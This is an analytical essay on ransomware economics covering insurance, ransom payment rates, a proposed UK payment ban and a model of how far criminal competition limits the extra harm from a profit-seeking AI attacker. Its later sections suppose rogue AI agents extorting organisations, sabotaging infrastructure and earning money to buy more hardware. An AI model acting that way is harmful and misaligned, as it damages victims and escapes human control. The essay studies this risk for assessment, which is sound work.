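Insurance affects willingness to pay by changing who bears the cost. If a policy refunds 80% of a ransom but nothing for downtime, a company willing to pay at most $300,000 of its own money could accept a demand of up to $1.5 million, because its own share would still be $300,000. If the policy covers ransom and downtime equally, the insurer bears both costs and has the same reason as an uninsured company to refuse an excessive demand. Insurers can also require better backups and bring in experienced negotiators, both of which should reduce payments.

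The evidence that insurance raises ransom payments is indirect. The Conti and LockBit chats suggest that criminals think it does, but their opinions are no substitute for comparing similar victims with and without insurance. Dutch police data show higher demands for insured victims, but higher demands don't necessarily lead to higher payments.

Insured victims do not always pay. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that just under 21% of the security company GuidePoint's 29 negotiation clients paid in the third quarter of 2026, although many were insured. Trent (2026), in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*, argues that insurance helps sustain ransomware, but the payment rates he cites do not separate insured victims from uninsured ones. Insurance probably raises the ransoms that gangs demand,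 but it is still unclear whether it makes victims more likely to pay.

### Paying for a key and paying for silence

A gang's reputation is more useful to a victim paying for a decryption key than to one paying to keep stolen data private. A victim can test a key on a few files before paying and will soon find out whether it works on the rest, but it can never confirm that the gang has deleted every copy of the stolen data.

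Paying for a decryption key did not always work in the early days. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues estimate, from a 2016 University of Kent survey, that about 65% of CryptoLocker victims who paid recovered their files. They think this was enough to give the criminals a decent reputation for honouring payments.

LockBit seemed to have a similar reputation for deleting data until police found paying victims' files on its servers in 2024. Many advisers had recommended paying because they thought LockBit had a strong financial reason to keep its promise, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). They had seen few leaks after payment, but one would also expect few leaks if the gang quietly kept the data.

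Two cases from 2026 show other ways that paying for silence can fail. In June a group called Icarus stole millions of customer records from the software supplier Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a separate criminal group also had the victims' names and samples of the data. Then someone leaked the internal chats of the Silent Ransom Group, which steals data without encrypting anything. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that the chats named several victims that had paid to keep their incidents secret.

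Gangs can also fail to deliver for stranger reasons. In January 2020, a group using Dharma ransomware disappeared for several weeks while negotiating with one of Coveware's clients. When the group returned, it wrote that a virus had sickened the whole team and that it could not continue. Coveware thought this was a bad excuse, but a few months later it decided the story was quite likely true, because it had evidence that the group was Chinese.

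Reputation may count for less now that the trade has split into smaller groups, because a gang with no brand has less to lose by cheating. In the third quarter of 2026, no group accounted for more than 6% of Coveware's cases, and criminals working without a gang's name had as many cases as the largest gang. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that fragmentation had also left fewer rules about whom criminals attack.

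The fall in the value of silence is clearest in the campaigns of Cl0p, which carries out its own attacks. For each of five campaigns Cl0p obtained a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to the maker, for which no fix exists) in a widely used business program. It copied data from as many of the program's users as it could and demanded money from each, without encrypting anything. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how many paid:

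| Program attacked | Organisations affected | Estimated share that paid | Payments this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | more than 100 | near 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | close to 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | about 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | several hundred | none among Coveware's cases | unknown |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | hundreds | no estimate, but very few responded | unknown |

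The Accellion flaw reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars, and Coveware thinks Cl0p probably earned tens of millions from it. Coveware concludes that returns weakened with each campaign. Its MOVEit figures do not quite fit that conclusion, because a 2.5% payment rate among so many victims implies more payments than in the Accellion campaign. The rate may also be low partly because the victim count includes organisations affected only indirectly, and Cl0p may have had trouble dealing with so many victims at once. The evidence for a real decline comes more from the two later campaigns.

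Coveware considers several explanations. Many MOVEit victims could work out for themselves what Cl0p had taken, and the Cleo data was not very sensitive. Neither explains the Oracle case, where victims mostly could not tell what was missing and the data was often sensitive, yet hardly anyone engaged with the gang. The remaining explanation is that organisations have learned that paying criminals to keep quiet achieves little. Paying does not remove the legal duty to report a breach, barely reduces the chance of lawsuits and leaves the criminals free to come back. Even replying carries risks, including "swatting", in which criminals make false emergency calls that send armed police to an executive's home.

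Cl0p has since tried again with Windchill, a program for managing product designs. The gang had named about 71 victims by late September 2026, and GuidePoint has not confirmed any payments. Payments that GuidePoint attributes to ShinyHunters, another gang that only steals data, averaged about $600,000 per victim in 2026. GuidePoint says this is because Cl0p took mostly engineering files, while customers' personal data brings more pressure from regulators. Gangs are also using AI to pick out the most damaging files, according to Arete (2026).

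Law firms are especially exposed because the secrets they hold belong to their clients. In the second quarter of 2026, the Silent Ransom Group collected enough from prominent firms to push up the average payment Coveware recorded by 176%. Such large payments were exceptions, as only 15% of all Coveware's clients facing a threat over stolen data alone paid that quarter, close to the lowest rate it had seen.

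This seems to conflict with Europol's finding that many victims are more willing to pay to keep their data private than to recover their files. Both could be true if Europol means double-extortion victims with good backups, who don't need a decryption key. Coveware expects some gangs to return to encryption because it has always been the stronger threat. A payment rate supports this prediction, but Coveware's owner, Veeam, sells backup software and benefits when customers worry about encryption.

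### How many victims pay, and how much

Recent estimates of the payment rate mostly fall between 20% and 31%. The estimates of a typical payment are much further apart:

| Source and period | Who is counted | Share who paid | Typical payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware, July–September 2026 | Its own clients | just over 20% | median $400,000, average $1,025,278 |
| GuidePoint, July–September 2026 | 29 negotiation clients | just under 21% | average $321,000 |
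| Verizon, 2026 report | Ransomware victims in the breaches it examined | 31% | not given here |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Payments traced on blockchains | 28% | median $59,556 |
| Sophos, 2026 survey | Organisations hit in the previous year | not given here | median $769,000 |

Much of the difference comes from which victims each source counts. Coveware and GuidePoint see victims that hire professional help, and GuidePoint says its cases tend to be severe, which makes paying more tempting. Sophos relies on what respondents remember and are willing to disclose. Chainalysis can also see small payments by victims that never sought help, which lowers its median.

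The firms' quarterly figures also vary widely. Coveware's median payment was $325,000 at the end of 2025, about $300,000 in the next quarter, $150,000 in the one after that and $400,000 in the latest. Coveware attributes the latest rise to gangs asking more of mid-sized companies while large ones resist the biggest demands. That may be right, but only about one client in five pays, so a few different cases could change the median a lot. At GuidePoint, the share of clients paying fell from 50% to 21% in a year, but the number paying fell from nine to about six.

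Chainalysis's estimated payment rate fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The last figure calls for caution because it is less than half the previous year's, and Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) says only that the rate has "potentially" reached a record low.

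The 2025 rate probably looks too low for two reasons. First, Chainalysis keeps finding payments long after a year ends, and its total for 2024 rose by about 10% after it was first published. A similar correction to the number of payments would raise the 2025 rate from 28% to about 31%. Second, gangs inflate the number of apparent victims. In 2025, Arete saw several repost old victims or copy names from other gangs' leak sites. Leak sites also omit many victims that paid, so they are a poor basis for estimating what share paid.

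The yearly totals are steadier. Chainalysis traced $1.1 billion in payments for 2023, $892 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025, and expects the 2025 total to reach or pass $900 million as it identifies more payments. Another tracing firm, TRM Labs, puts the 2025 total at about $850 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026).

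Chainalysis and TRM Labs can both count only payments they have linked to criminals, so their agreement doesn't show that their totals are complete. *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) says that tracing firms report only what they can prove with more than 99% accuracy, and so miss a good deal of crime. Their totals should be read as minimums. The trend is more reliable than the totals, provided the share of payments they miss stays about the same.

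In 2025, gangs earned slightly less than the year before but claimed 50% more victims, so their income per claimed victim fell by almost 40%. If the payment rates are also right, gangs collected about a third fewer payments, and the average payment was about 40% larger. Corsin Camichel, who runs the leak-site tracker eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that this "suggests attackers are working harder for diminishing returns". Some of the extra victims may be false claims, though, so income per real victim probably fell by less.

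These totals measure what attracts criminals, but they are a poor guide to the harm. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused an estimated £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion) of economic damage, about three times all the ransoms Chainalysis traced that year.

Governments have little ransomware data of their own. British businesses made just over 300 voluntary ransomware reports to the government's Report Fraud service in the past year, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). Australia already requires victims to report ransom payments, and a British MP cited its system as a success in a debate published by Westminster Brief. Mandatory reports could eventually correct private firms' figures, at least for the organisations that have to file them.

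### Should governments ban payments?

On 3 December 2026 the British government confirmed plans to ban ransom payments by public bodies, including hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. The ban is not yet law, and the government intends to include it in a forthcoming National Security Bill. Three-quarters of respondents to a 2025 public consultation supported a ban, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions, Security Minster Say*.

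Other organisations could still pay. Medium and large ones would have to report an attack within 72 hours and send a further report after 28 days (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). An earlier proposal would have made victims tell officials before paying, so that the government could stop payments to criminals under sanctions. The new plans do not mention that requirement, and victims would disclose a payment only after making it.

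The argument for banning ransom payments is that victims ignore the harm to others when they decide whether to pay. A ransom may save one hospital £4 million, but it also pays for the next attack and encourages gangs to try other hospitals. If no hospital could pay, the expected income from attacking one would fall to almost nothing. A hospital could promise on its own never to pay, but few gangs would believe it once patients were in danger, and a law would make that promise more believable.

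Critics doubt that gangs would notice a ban on payments. Experts quoted by Martin point out that most attacks are opportunistic, so criminals may be inside a network before they know whose it is. The government also won't publish a list of the infrastructure operators covered, for security reasons. A government spokesperson did not respond when Martin asked how a ban could deter attackers who cannot tell whether a victim is barred from paying.

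This objection is strong for a supplier like Synnovis but weaker for a school or a council. Gangs look up the organisations they have reached before committing staff to them, and a council is easy to recognise. A ban could therefore deter them at that stage, even if it had no effect on the original break-in. But gangs have access to far more networks than their staff can exploit, so they would lose little by giving up councils and could use the time to attack private companies that can still pay. A ban limited to some sectors would probably displace more attacks than it prevented.

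The ban would do the most harm to institutions that gangs attack despite it. A hospital with no usable backups could no longer pay for a decryption key, and its patients would wait longer for treatment. The government has promised £90 million alongside the ban, but that money is for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which the ban does not cover.

The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that there would be national security exemptions. These could spare the country the worst outcomes, but they also weaken the deterrent. If gangs believe ministers will allow payment once an attack is serious enough, they have a reason to make their attacks more serious.

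## Why might criminals leave few easy targets for an AI?

Payment bans and better backups reduce the number of organisations worth attacking, and gangs have to share the ones that are left. An AI that attacked organisations for money would have to share them too. The case for thinking that it would add less harm than its skill alone suggests goes like this:

1. The number of easy targets is limited at any given time.
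2. Criminals search for easy targets constantly, using methods that work.
3. After an attack, an organisation often repairs its weaknesses or cannot afford a second ransom, so it is no longer an easy target.
4. A newcomer with similar skills therefore finds fewer easy targets than it would if it were alone. Criminals would also have hit some of its victims anyway, so part of the harm it does is not new.

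Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, so the list is pieced together from points made by people who were mostly discussing other topics.

The discussions that followed OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 came fairly close to arguing that criminals leave few easy targets for an AI. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten commented that even before ChatGPT, many botnets (networks of hacked machines) competed for their victims' computing resources. The commenter was arguing that AI is one more hacking tool, and did not add that this competition would leave less for an AI. Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta, told the podcast ChinaTalk that what matters is how much damage AI causes that would not have happened otherwise. His example was phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages to get people to reveal passwords or open malware. AI improves the English in these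 messages, but plenty of people clicked on the badly written ones. Saxe was talking about AI as a better tool for existing criminals, though, and he thinks cybercrime could get a lot worse.

The size of past losses would be a reason for calm even if easy targets were plentiful. John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI points out in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that NotPetya, perhaps the most expensive cyberattack in history, cost $10 billion, and that most very large attacks cost hundreds of millions.

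The argument from scarcity matters most for estimates that give an AI a share of existing crime. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, calculated that rogue AI agents with 5% of the market in business email compromise would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In these scams, criminals typically pose as a boss or a supplier to divert a payment. METR wanted to know whether the agents could earn enough to acquire more hardware, so it didn't need to consider whether they would take this money from human scammers. An estimate of harm would have to account for that, because total losses would stay the same if the agents' 5% came entirely from human scammers' share.

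### How firm are the premises?

People in the security industry disagree about whether easy targets are limited. Sophos' *laughter in the dark tales of absurdity* describes an increasingly crowded ransomware trade whose members compete for targets. But Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET told Axios in *AI ransomware attacks are coming* (2025) that there is "just so much low-hanging fruit out there". RUSI similarly considers the supply of victims effectively unlimited.

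An attack removes some easy targets, but not all. Many victims clean up their networks afterwards. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias argued that companies are better off if a teenager hacks them and defaces their website before a Russian ransomware gang gets in, presumably because the prank prompts them to fix the weakness. But Sophos reports that competing gangs sometimes hit the same organisation. Access brokers may sell the same access to several buyers, and other criminals can use the data that a gang publishes on its leak site. Gangs used to throw rivals off the machines they had hacked, but Sophos sees signs that ransomware gangs now do this less.

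### Phishing as an overused common resource

The economic theory behind the argument comes from fishing. Nobody can keep other boats out of open waters, so boats keep joining as long as fishing pays better than other work. The stock of fish shrinks until the average crew earns no more than it could elsewhere. This is an example of the "tragedy of the commons", where people who share a resource ruin it because each gains by taking more.

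Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, apply the same reasoning to phishing. In their model, *X* is the total amount of money that phishers could steal, *f*(*X*) is how fast that pool would grow if they left it alone, and *H* is what they steal per year:

> yearly change in *X* = *f*(*X*) − *m* × *H*

The factor *m* is at least one, because each stolen dollar leaves the pool. It may be higher, since people who have lost money tend to guard the rest more carefully. Phishers can keep a steady income only if the pool grows as fast as they drain it, so *H* must equal *f*(*X*)/*m*.

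The pool's growth, *f*(*X*), depends on its size. A small pool grows slowly because there is little to build on, and a pool near its ceiling grows slowly because there is little room left. As phishers put in more effort and shrink the pool, the amount they can steal each year therefore rises, peaks and then falls. Nobody can stop them at the peak, so new phishers keep joining until an hour of phishing earns them no more than an hour of other work would.

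Automation can therefore reduce the total amount stolen, because it draws in more phishers and each then makes less. Suppose that when *n* phishers are at work, each makes 10 − *n* thousand dollars a month (the figures are invented). If they could earn $2,000 a month in other jobs, phishers join until there are eight of them, and together they steal $16,000. Now suppose that a new tool saves so much work that phishing is worthwhile for $1,000. A ninth phisher joins, each makes $1,000, and the total falls to $9,000. Herley told Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* that automation turns phishing into low-skill work, which pays low-skill wages.

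But this happens only if criminals are already overusing the pool. If phishing is worthwhile only when it earns each phisher at least $7,000 a month, there will be three phishers, who steal a total of $21,000 a month. A tool that lowers the threshold to $6,000 brings in a fourth and raises the total to $24,000.

Herley and Florêncio anticipate this objection and reply that newcomers would keep arriving until the pool was past its peak, unless phishing cost too much or something kept people out. They also cite a survey in which 66% of people had received phishing emails, so there was no large untouched population left. Their reply is convincing for phishing, which one thief took up with $60 worth of software, but less so for ransomware, where an attack can take weeks of skilled work and both exceptions may apply.

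Criminals might leave few easy targets for an AI because profits in an open market can be expected to vanish quickly. News of gold in the Klondike reached Seattle in July 1897. More than 100,000 people set out within six months, and the gold was mostly gone by the summer of 1899. English privateers who plundered Spanish and French ships from 1625 lost their excess profits within four years.

The evidence that phishers had also depleted their pool of easy targets is weaker. Herley and Florêncio estimate that 0.37% of America's 165 million internet users typed a password into a phishing site each year, that half of them had their accounts compromised, and that each of those lost $200. That comes to $61 million a year, about a fiftieth of a widely reported survey estimate. They warn that their figure could be off by a factor of two or more. They use the survey's median loss of $200 rather than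 its average of $886 because a few exaggerated claims can raise an average a lot, but a median also does not reflect real large losses. With the average, the total would be about $270 million. Either total is small for a crime with tens of thousands of participants, which fits the theory but does not show that phishers had depleted the pool.

*The Cybercrime Wave That Wasn't*, a *New York Times* article by Florêncio and Herley (2012), extended their doubts to cybercrime in general. In a passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *cybercrime sucks for criminal* (2012), they describe a business with slim profits and ruthless competition, where stolen card numbers sell for pennies on the dollar because they are hard to turn into money. One reader of Schneier's *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* (2012) complained that Herley exaggerated too.

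The growth of ransomware since then shows a limit of the theory. Extortion gave criminals a way around the difficulty of turning stolen data into money. The theory explains why income falls when many criminals use one method on one group of victims, but it cannot predict when someone will find a new method or a new group.

### Criminals automated the search long ago

The best-supported premise is that criminals search constantly. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware from encrypting files in 2017, argues for it in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, an essay from September 2026. He estimates that an empty web server on the internet would receive hundreds of thousands of automated hacking attempts a day. Hutchins calls these the remains of automated attacks that "pick off the lowest hanging fruit". Some still come from WannaCry, because his intervention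 did not stop it from spreading.

Automated attacks are much older than generative AI. In 1988 the Morris Worm, written by a Cornell student, infected 10% of the internet within a day. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of infected systems every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable one in under ten minutes. An AI using the same method 15 minutes later would have found hardly any vulnerable machines still uninfected.

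These examples concern machines, but a gang needs an organisation that will pay. Hutchins says criminals have often automated the break-in, but people still do most of the work of spreading through a victim's network. Automated searches therefore find far more openings than gangs can use, as happened with Conti. An organisation may still be an easy target for anyone with time to attack it, even if a scanner has already found it or a broker is selling its password.

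Hutchins suspects that gangs have not automated the rest of the attack because they are "winning consistently already", which fits the view in RUSI's commentary that criminals innovate when their income falls. This counts against a shortage of easy targets, since gangs that were running out of them would have more reason to improve their methods.

Hutchins also wrote that attacks automated with AI were extremely rare. A month later, most of the 16 cybersecurity firms in a Reuters survey reported sharp rises in breaches, which Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) links to AI tools. One gang had more victims than it had time for, and told one who was trying to pay that it was too busy to deal with the ransom.

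### How many of a newcomer's victims are additional?

How much harm a new attacker adds depends on what would have happened to its victims otherwise. A simple model illustrates this, but its numbers are not estimates.

Suppose that *R* new easy targets appear each year, for instance because someone discovers a flaw in a common program or a company neglects its updates. Owners fix easy targets at a yearly rate δ without having suffered an attack. Criminals hit them at a yearly rate *E*, the exploitation rate. The number of easy targets settles where as many disappear as appear:

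> easy targets at any one time = *R* / (δ + *E*)

Both rates compare a year's events with the number of easy targets that exist at any one time. *E* can be one or more because a company that becomes an easy target in March may suffer an attack in May, while other companies take its place.

Each easy target eventually disappears in one of two ways: criminals hit it or its owner fixes it. The chance that criminals get there first is *E* / (δ + *E*). This is also the displacement, the share of a newcomer's victims whom other attackers would have hit anyway:

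> displacement = *E* / (δ + *E*)

Let *R* be 10,000 and δ be 0.5, so that an easy target would last two years on average if there were no attackers. A newcomer adds 0.01 to the exploitation rate, which means that it hits 1% of the easy targets per year. The result depends heavily on what the existing criminals are doing:

| | Criminals exploit most easy targets (*E* = 1) | Criminals exploit few (*E* = 0.05) |
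|---|---|---|
| Easy targets before the newcomer arrives | 6,667 | 18,182 |
| Existing criminals' victims per year | 6,667 | 909 |
| Newcomer's victims per year | 66 | 179 |
| Displacement | 67% | 9% |
| Newcomer's additional victims per year | 22 | 162 |

Competition reduces the harm a newcomer adds. At the high exploitation rate, the newcomer finds fewer victims, and existing criminals would have hit two-thirds of them anyway. With no other criminals, the newcomer would hit about 196 organisations a year. Using that figure as the added harm would overstate it almost ninefold at the high exploitation rate, but by only about a fifth at the low one.

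The same formula can be used to estimate the effect of giving existing gangs better tools. Saxe roughly guesses that AI could make criminals three times as productive, as he thinks it has made software engineers. If that tripled the exploitation rate, the number of victims would rise by 29% from the high starting point and by 154% from the low one.

The disagreement about scarcity is therefore over how large *E* is relative to δ. A newcomer adds few victims if criminals hit easy targets much faster than owners fix them, but almost all of its victims are additional if owners fix most of those targets before any criminal arrives. In the high-exploitation case, a new attacker adds little only because existing criminals already hit more than seven times as many organisations as in the low case.

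In one respect, this model supports the scarcity argument less than Herley and Florêncio's does. In their model, the pool regrows from whatever is left of it, so overuse can reduce the total amount stolen. In this one, *R* stays the same however many organisations criminals hit, and more attacks always produce more victims, though at a diminishing rate. A constant *R* seems to suit ransomware better, because new flaws and neglected updates keep appearing regardless of how many easy targets there were before.

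### What the model assumes

The model assumes that the newcomer has the same skills as existing criminals. An AI that could breach organisations beyond the gangs' reach would face no competition for them, so displacement among those targets would be close to zero. The model also assumes that the kind of target stays the same. If AI made attacks so cheap that small companies became worth extorting, *R* would rise, and we could infer little about the new targets from the old exploitation rate.

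The attackers in the model want only money. An attacker that wanted to sabotage a water company or use a laboratory's computers would choose its victims for other reasons, and might well pick organisations that gangs ignore because they cannot pay a ransom.

The calculation also assumes that each attack removes exactly one easy target, which means setting *m* to one in Herley and Florêncio's model. If half of all victims stayed as vulnerable and as able to pay as before, the newcomer in the high case would carry out about 100 attacks a year instead of 66, and about 50 of them would be additional. If each attack instead prompted one other organisation to fix its weaknesses, the newcomer would carry out about 40, of which only eight would be additional. Some victims are attacked again and some attacks prompt other organisations to improve their security, so the true figures could be higher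 or lower.

The model assumes that existing criminals do not react to the newcomer, but in an open market they would. If the newcomer makes easy targets harder to find, gangs that were barely breaking even give up, and this continues until the rest earn as much as before. The total number of victims then returns to its old level, so displacement is 100%. This strongest version of the scarcity argument probably overstates displacement. Gangs may take years to leave, and RUSI's account of the trade suggests that some would respond to falling income by finding new methods. The victims of those methods would then be part of the harm the newcomer caused.

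The model also doesn't account for timing. In the high case an easy target lasts eight months on average, so the newcomer may attack a victim counted as displaced months before a gang would have. This matters little if the newcomer hits one or two organisations a week. But if an AI hit thousands in a day, incident-response firms could not help them all, and the damage would be greater than if gangs had attacked the same organisations over a year.

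The attack rates for Dutch companies do not show how high *E* is, because they cover all companies of a given size and *E* covers only the easy targets among them. Suppose criminals hit 2% of all companies each year. *E* is then 0.04 if half of the companies are easy targets, and 1 if only one in 50 is.

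## Are the easy targets really used up?

Nobody has measured the exploitation rate, but a shortage of easy targets should have visible effects. Access to company networks would become more expensive, gangs would find each other in the same networks more often, and each gang would find fewer victims or earn less from them. If easy targets were plentiful, gangs would have working access that they never got round to using.

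Whether easy targets remain for an AI also depends on what limits ransomware gangs. Some remain if gangs lack the time to attack every organisation they can breach, but not if they have already breached them all. If the limit is that few victims will pay, a newcomer earns little but can still do plenty of damage.

### The price of access

The average price of access has fallen to less than a third of its 2023 level, which suggests that access is plentiful. Darkweb IQ, which collected the prices, attributes the fall to automation and a flood of stolen passwords. The Record reports that Darkweb IQ told Chainalysis there was an "oversupply of cheap but operationally constrained inventory".

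A lower price could also mean that gangs want less access, since access is worth less when fewer victims pay. But weaker demand should reduce the number of sales as well as the price, and the number of offers rose for a while. In each of the first six months of 2025, Darkweb IQ counted between 87% and 278% more private offers than a year earlier, according to *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*. Offers then fell from a peak of 1,127 in June to 460 in November, and in January 2026 they were only 4% higher than a year earlier. Public listings also declined over that year, which ZeroFox, a threat-intelligence firm, thinks reflects a maturing market more than reduced activity.

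Much of the cheap access seems to be "operationally constrained" because it gives only limited rights, so the buyer still has to do most of the work of taking over the network. Access that gives control of a company's whole network still sells at a premium. Gangs may therefore have more openings than they want and still compete for the good ones.

A reported jump in the price of access to hacked networks is probably weak evidence that easy targets are running out. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) reports that the average asking price on criminal forums rose from $2,726 to $113,275 in a year. But Rapid7, a security company, had added two forums to its sample, RAMP and DarkForums, which supplied 429 of the 530 listings. Asking prices on RAMP averaged almost $6,400, so those on DarkForums must have averaged roughly $260,000 to produce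 the overall figure, if every listing counts equally. Rapid7 describes DarkForums as a place for low- to mid-tier sellers with fairly open registration, so few buyers probably paid such sums.

Among the forums Rapid7 covered in both years, asking prices rose sixfold on Exploit, a long-established Russian-language forum, but halved on BreachForums. Prices on Exploit rose even though the listings offered access to much smaller companies than before. This rise is the best evidence for scarcity in the price data, but it comes from 53 listings and may mean that the access was better rather than scarcer.

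Averages are a poor guide because a few offers for giant companies can raise them a lot. In an older KELA survey, the typical price was $1,000 and the mean was $5,400 (Dark Reading's *Average Cost to Buy Access to a Compromised Company*). In the second half of 2024, 39% of sales were still priced between $500 and $1,000 (Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*), so ordinary access does not seem to have become expensive.

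### Access that gangs don't use

A ransomware gang called The Gentlemen has the largest known stock of unused access. It probably started in September 2025 with some 14,700 FortiGate devices (security appliances at the edge of company networks) that its members had already compromised. It also had 969 working VPN logins. Yet it listed only 166 victims in the first quarter of 2026, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026).

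The gang has sped up since. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) puts the gang's third-quarter total at 339. Even at that pace, it would need almost 11 years to attack one organisation for every device.

A device is not necessarily an easy target, though. Some organisations own several devices, others are too small to be worth attacking, and owners repair or replace devices all the time. If one device in ten belonged to a separate organisation worth attacking, the stock would last about 13 months. The gang's yearly exploitation rate would then be 0.92, compared with 0.09 if every device were an easy target. At the repair rate used in the earlier example, a newcomer's displacement would be about 65% at the higher exploitation rate and 15% at the lower one. We know from the stockpile that gangs leave access unused, but we can't tell from it how many easy targets they leave.

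It does seem to have influenced whom the gang attacked. Only 13% of its victims in early 2026 were in the United States, compared with about half for ransomware gangs in general, and 11% were in Thailand. Check Point Research thinks the gang attacks wherever it has access, though it may also be avoiding the American police.

Criminals sometimes leave a software flaw unused. Cl0p attacked users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program, in May 2023, but the risk consultancy Kroll found signs that the gang had been experimenting with ways to do so since July 2021, Cybersecurity Dive reports. A gang short of targets would have had a strong reason to strike sooner. But Cl0p may have needed the time to make the attack work, and it ran another campaign, against GoAnywhere, in the meantime.

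### What limits gangs if access does not

Three of the sources that describe easy targets as plentiful rely more on judgement than on counts. Lyne and MacColl, in their RUSI commentary, attribute the "effectively unlimited" supply of victims to poor security around the world. Tony Anscombe's remark to Axios about low-hanging fruit explained why gangs had little reason to adopt AI. Murphy and Stone make the most detailed case. They argue that before AI, vulnerable companies were plentiful, but a lack of skilled people and the fear of arrest limited the number of attacks. Many people with the right skills could earn a good living legally.

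Murphy and Stone's evidence is indirect. They cite Conti's job advertisements, which suggest that the gang could have attacked more companies if it had had more staff, and surveys showing that businesses install updates slowly. The surveys show only that many companies are insecure, and Murphy and Stone themselves say that criminals have too little to gain from attacking many of them.

The way criminals divide the money supports the argument that skilled labour is scarcer than access. Suppliers of something scarce can usually charge a lot for it. Access brokers received at least $14 million in traceable payments in 2025, less than 2% of what victims paid in ransoms. Affiliates keep far more, even after paying their suppliers. The broker figure is incomplete, and many gangs find their own way in, but if access were the hardest thing to get, brokers would probably earn much more. Skilled attackers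 also find new employers quickly. Check Point Research describes a recurring pattern in which police break up a gang and the surviving gangs recruit its affiliates and grow.

Stolen data takes time to handle too. Lyne and MacColl write that gangs have tended to copy whole databases without the staff, knowledge or English to find what was valuable in them. DragonForce, a ransomware service, now offers to search stolen collections of more than 300 gigabytes for the most damaging material. Other gangs, such as the Silent Ransom Group, skip encryption, which lets them breach and extort victims faster, according to Coveware.

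There is less evidence that laundering limits gangs. American and European authorities sanctioned or charged people behind several laundering and hosting services in 2025, which must have raised costs. But gangs' total income fell only slightly that year, and there is no sign that they passed up victims because they could not launder the ransoms.

Police pressure can stop a single gang. Devman listed 82 victims in the last quarter of 2025. Interpol put its operator on a wanted list in January 2026, and by early February all of its leak sites were offline. Across all gangs, however, the number of listed victims stayed close to 700 a month in the first quarter of 2026. Police pressure may also change where gangs attack. American organisations used to make up more than half of LockBit's victims, but they made up only 21% in early 2026, after the police operation against it. Check Point Research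 thinks LockBit is likely trying to avoid the countries that pursue it, though it may simply have recruited affiliates with access elsewhere.

### Too many victims at once

Cl0p's MOVEit campaign is the best-known case of a gang having more victims than it could handle. An analyst at the security firm Fox-IT told TechTarget that about 2,500 MOVEit servers were reachable from the internet when the flaw became public. Gangs normally contact each victim individually, but Cl0p told its victims to get in touch by 14 June, and named a dozen of them when the deadline passed. By early July, close to 300 victims were known.

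Brett Callow of the security company Emsisoft thought Cl0p was staggering the release of victims' names to avoid "more simultaneous negotiations than they can handle". In Computer Weekly's *One month after MOVEit*, Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, an incident-response firm that worked on many of the cases, said Cl0p was a small team whose members had "overwhelmed themselves" and were making mistakes. Christopher Budd of Sophos compared the gang to a helpdesk swamped over the holidays.

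A rough calculation shows why Cl0p might have waited for victims to write first. If each negotiation took ten hours, 2,500 of them would keep ten negotiators busy for more than a year. If only one victim in ten made contact, the same ten people could finish those negotiations in about six weeks, and those victims would be the most likely to pay.

All of this comes from outsiders watching the gang's behaviour. Cl0p had named more than 50 GoAnywhere victims in a single day that March, so publishing names was not the difficulty. It is also unclear how much money the gang lost by being understaffed. Carmakal said many MOVEit victims had paid, Coveware's chief executive guessed "very few, if any", and Budd said none of the victims Sophos worked with had paid. If most victims were never going to pay, extra negotiators would have brought in little money.

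MOVEit was also unusual because it produced thousands of victims within days, whereas most gangs can choose how many attacks to start. Even so, in autumn 2026 another gang told a paying victim that it was too busy to deal with the ransom, which suggests that the problem is not confined to Cl0p.

Lyne and MacColl use MOVEit to argue that a surge of newly discovered software flaws would not greatly increase the number of ransomware victims. Their argument holds only as long as people have to spend so much time on each victim.

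### When gangs collide

If gangs were competing for a small number of organisations, they would often attack the same ones. Sophos' *Hive, LockBit and BlackCat Ransomware Gangs Consecutively Attack the Same Network* (2022) describes a striking example, a company that three gangs attacked in spring 2022. LockBit's ransomware ran first, Hive's followed about two hours later, and BlackCat's came two weeks after that. LockBit's and Hive's programs kept encrypting each other's locked files as if they were new, so some files were encrypted five times. To recover them, the company would have had to pay BlackCat before it could read the other two ransom notes.

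John Shier of Sophos suggested that gangs might tolerate each other because they recognise that a competitive market has a "finite number of 'resources'". He offered other explanations, including that several attacks at once might make a victim more likely to pay.

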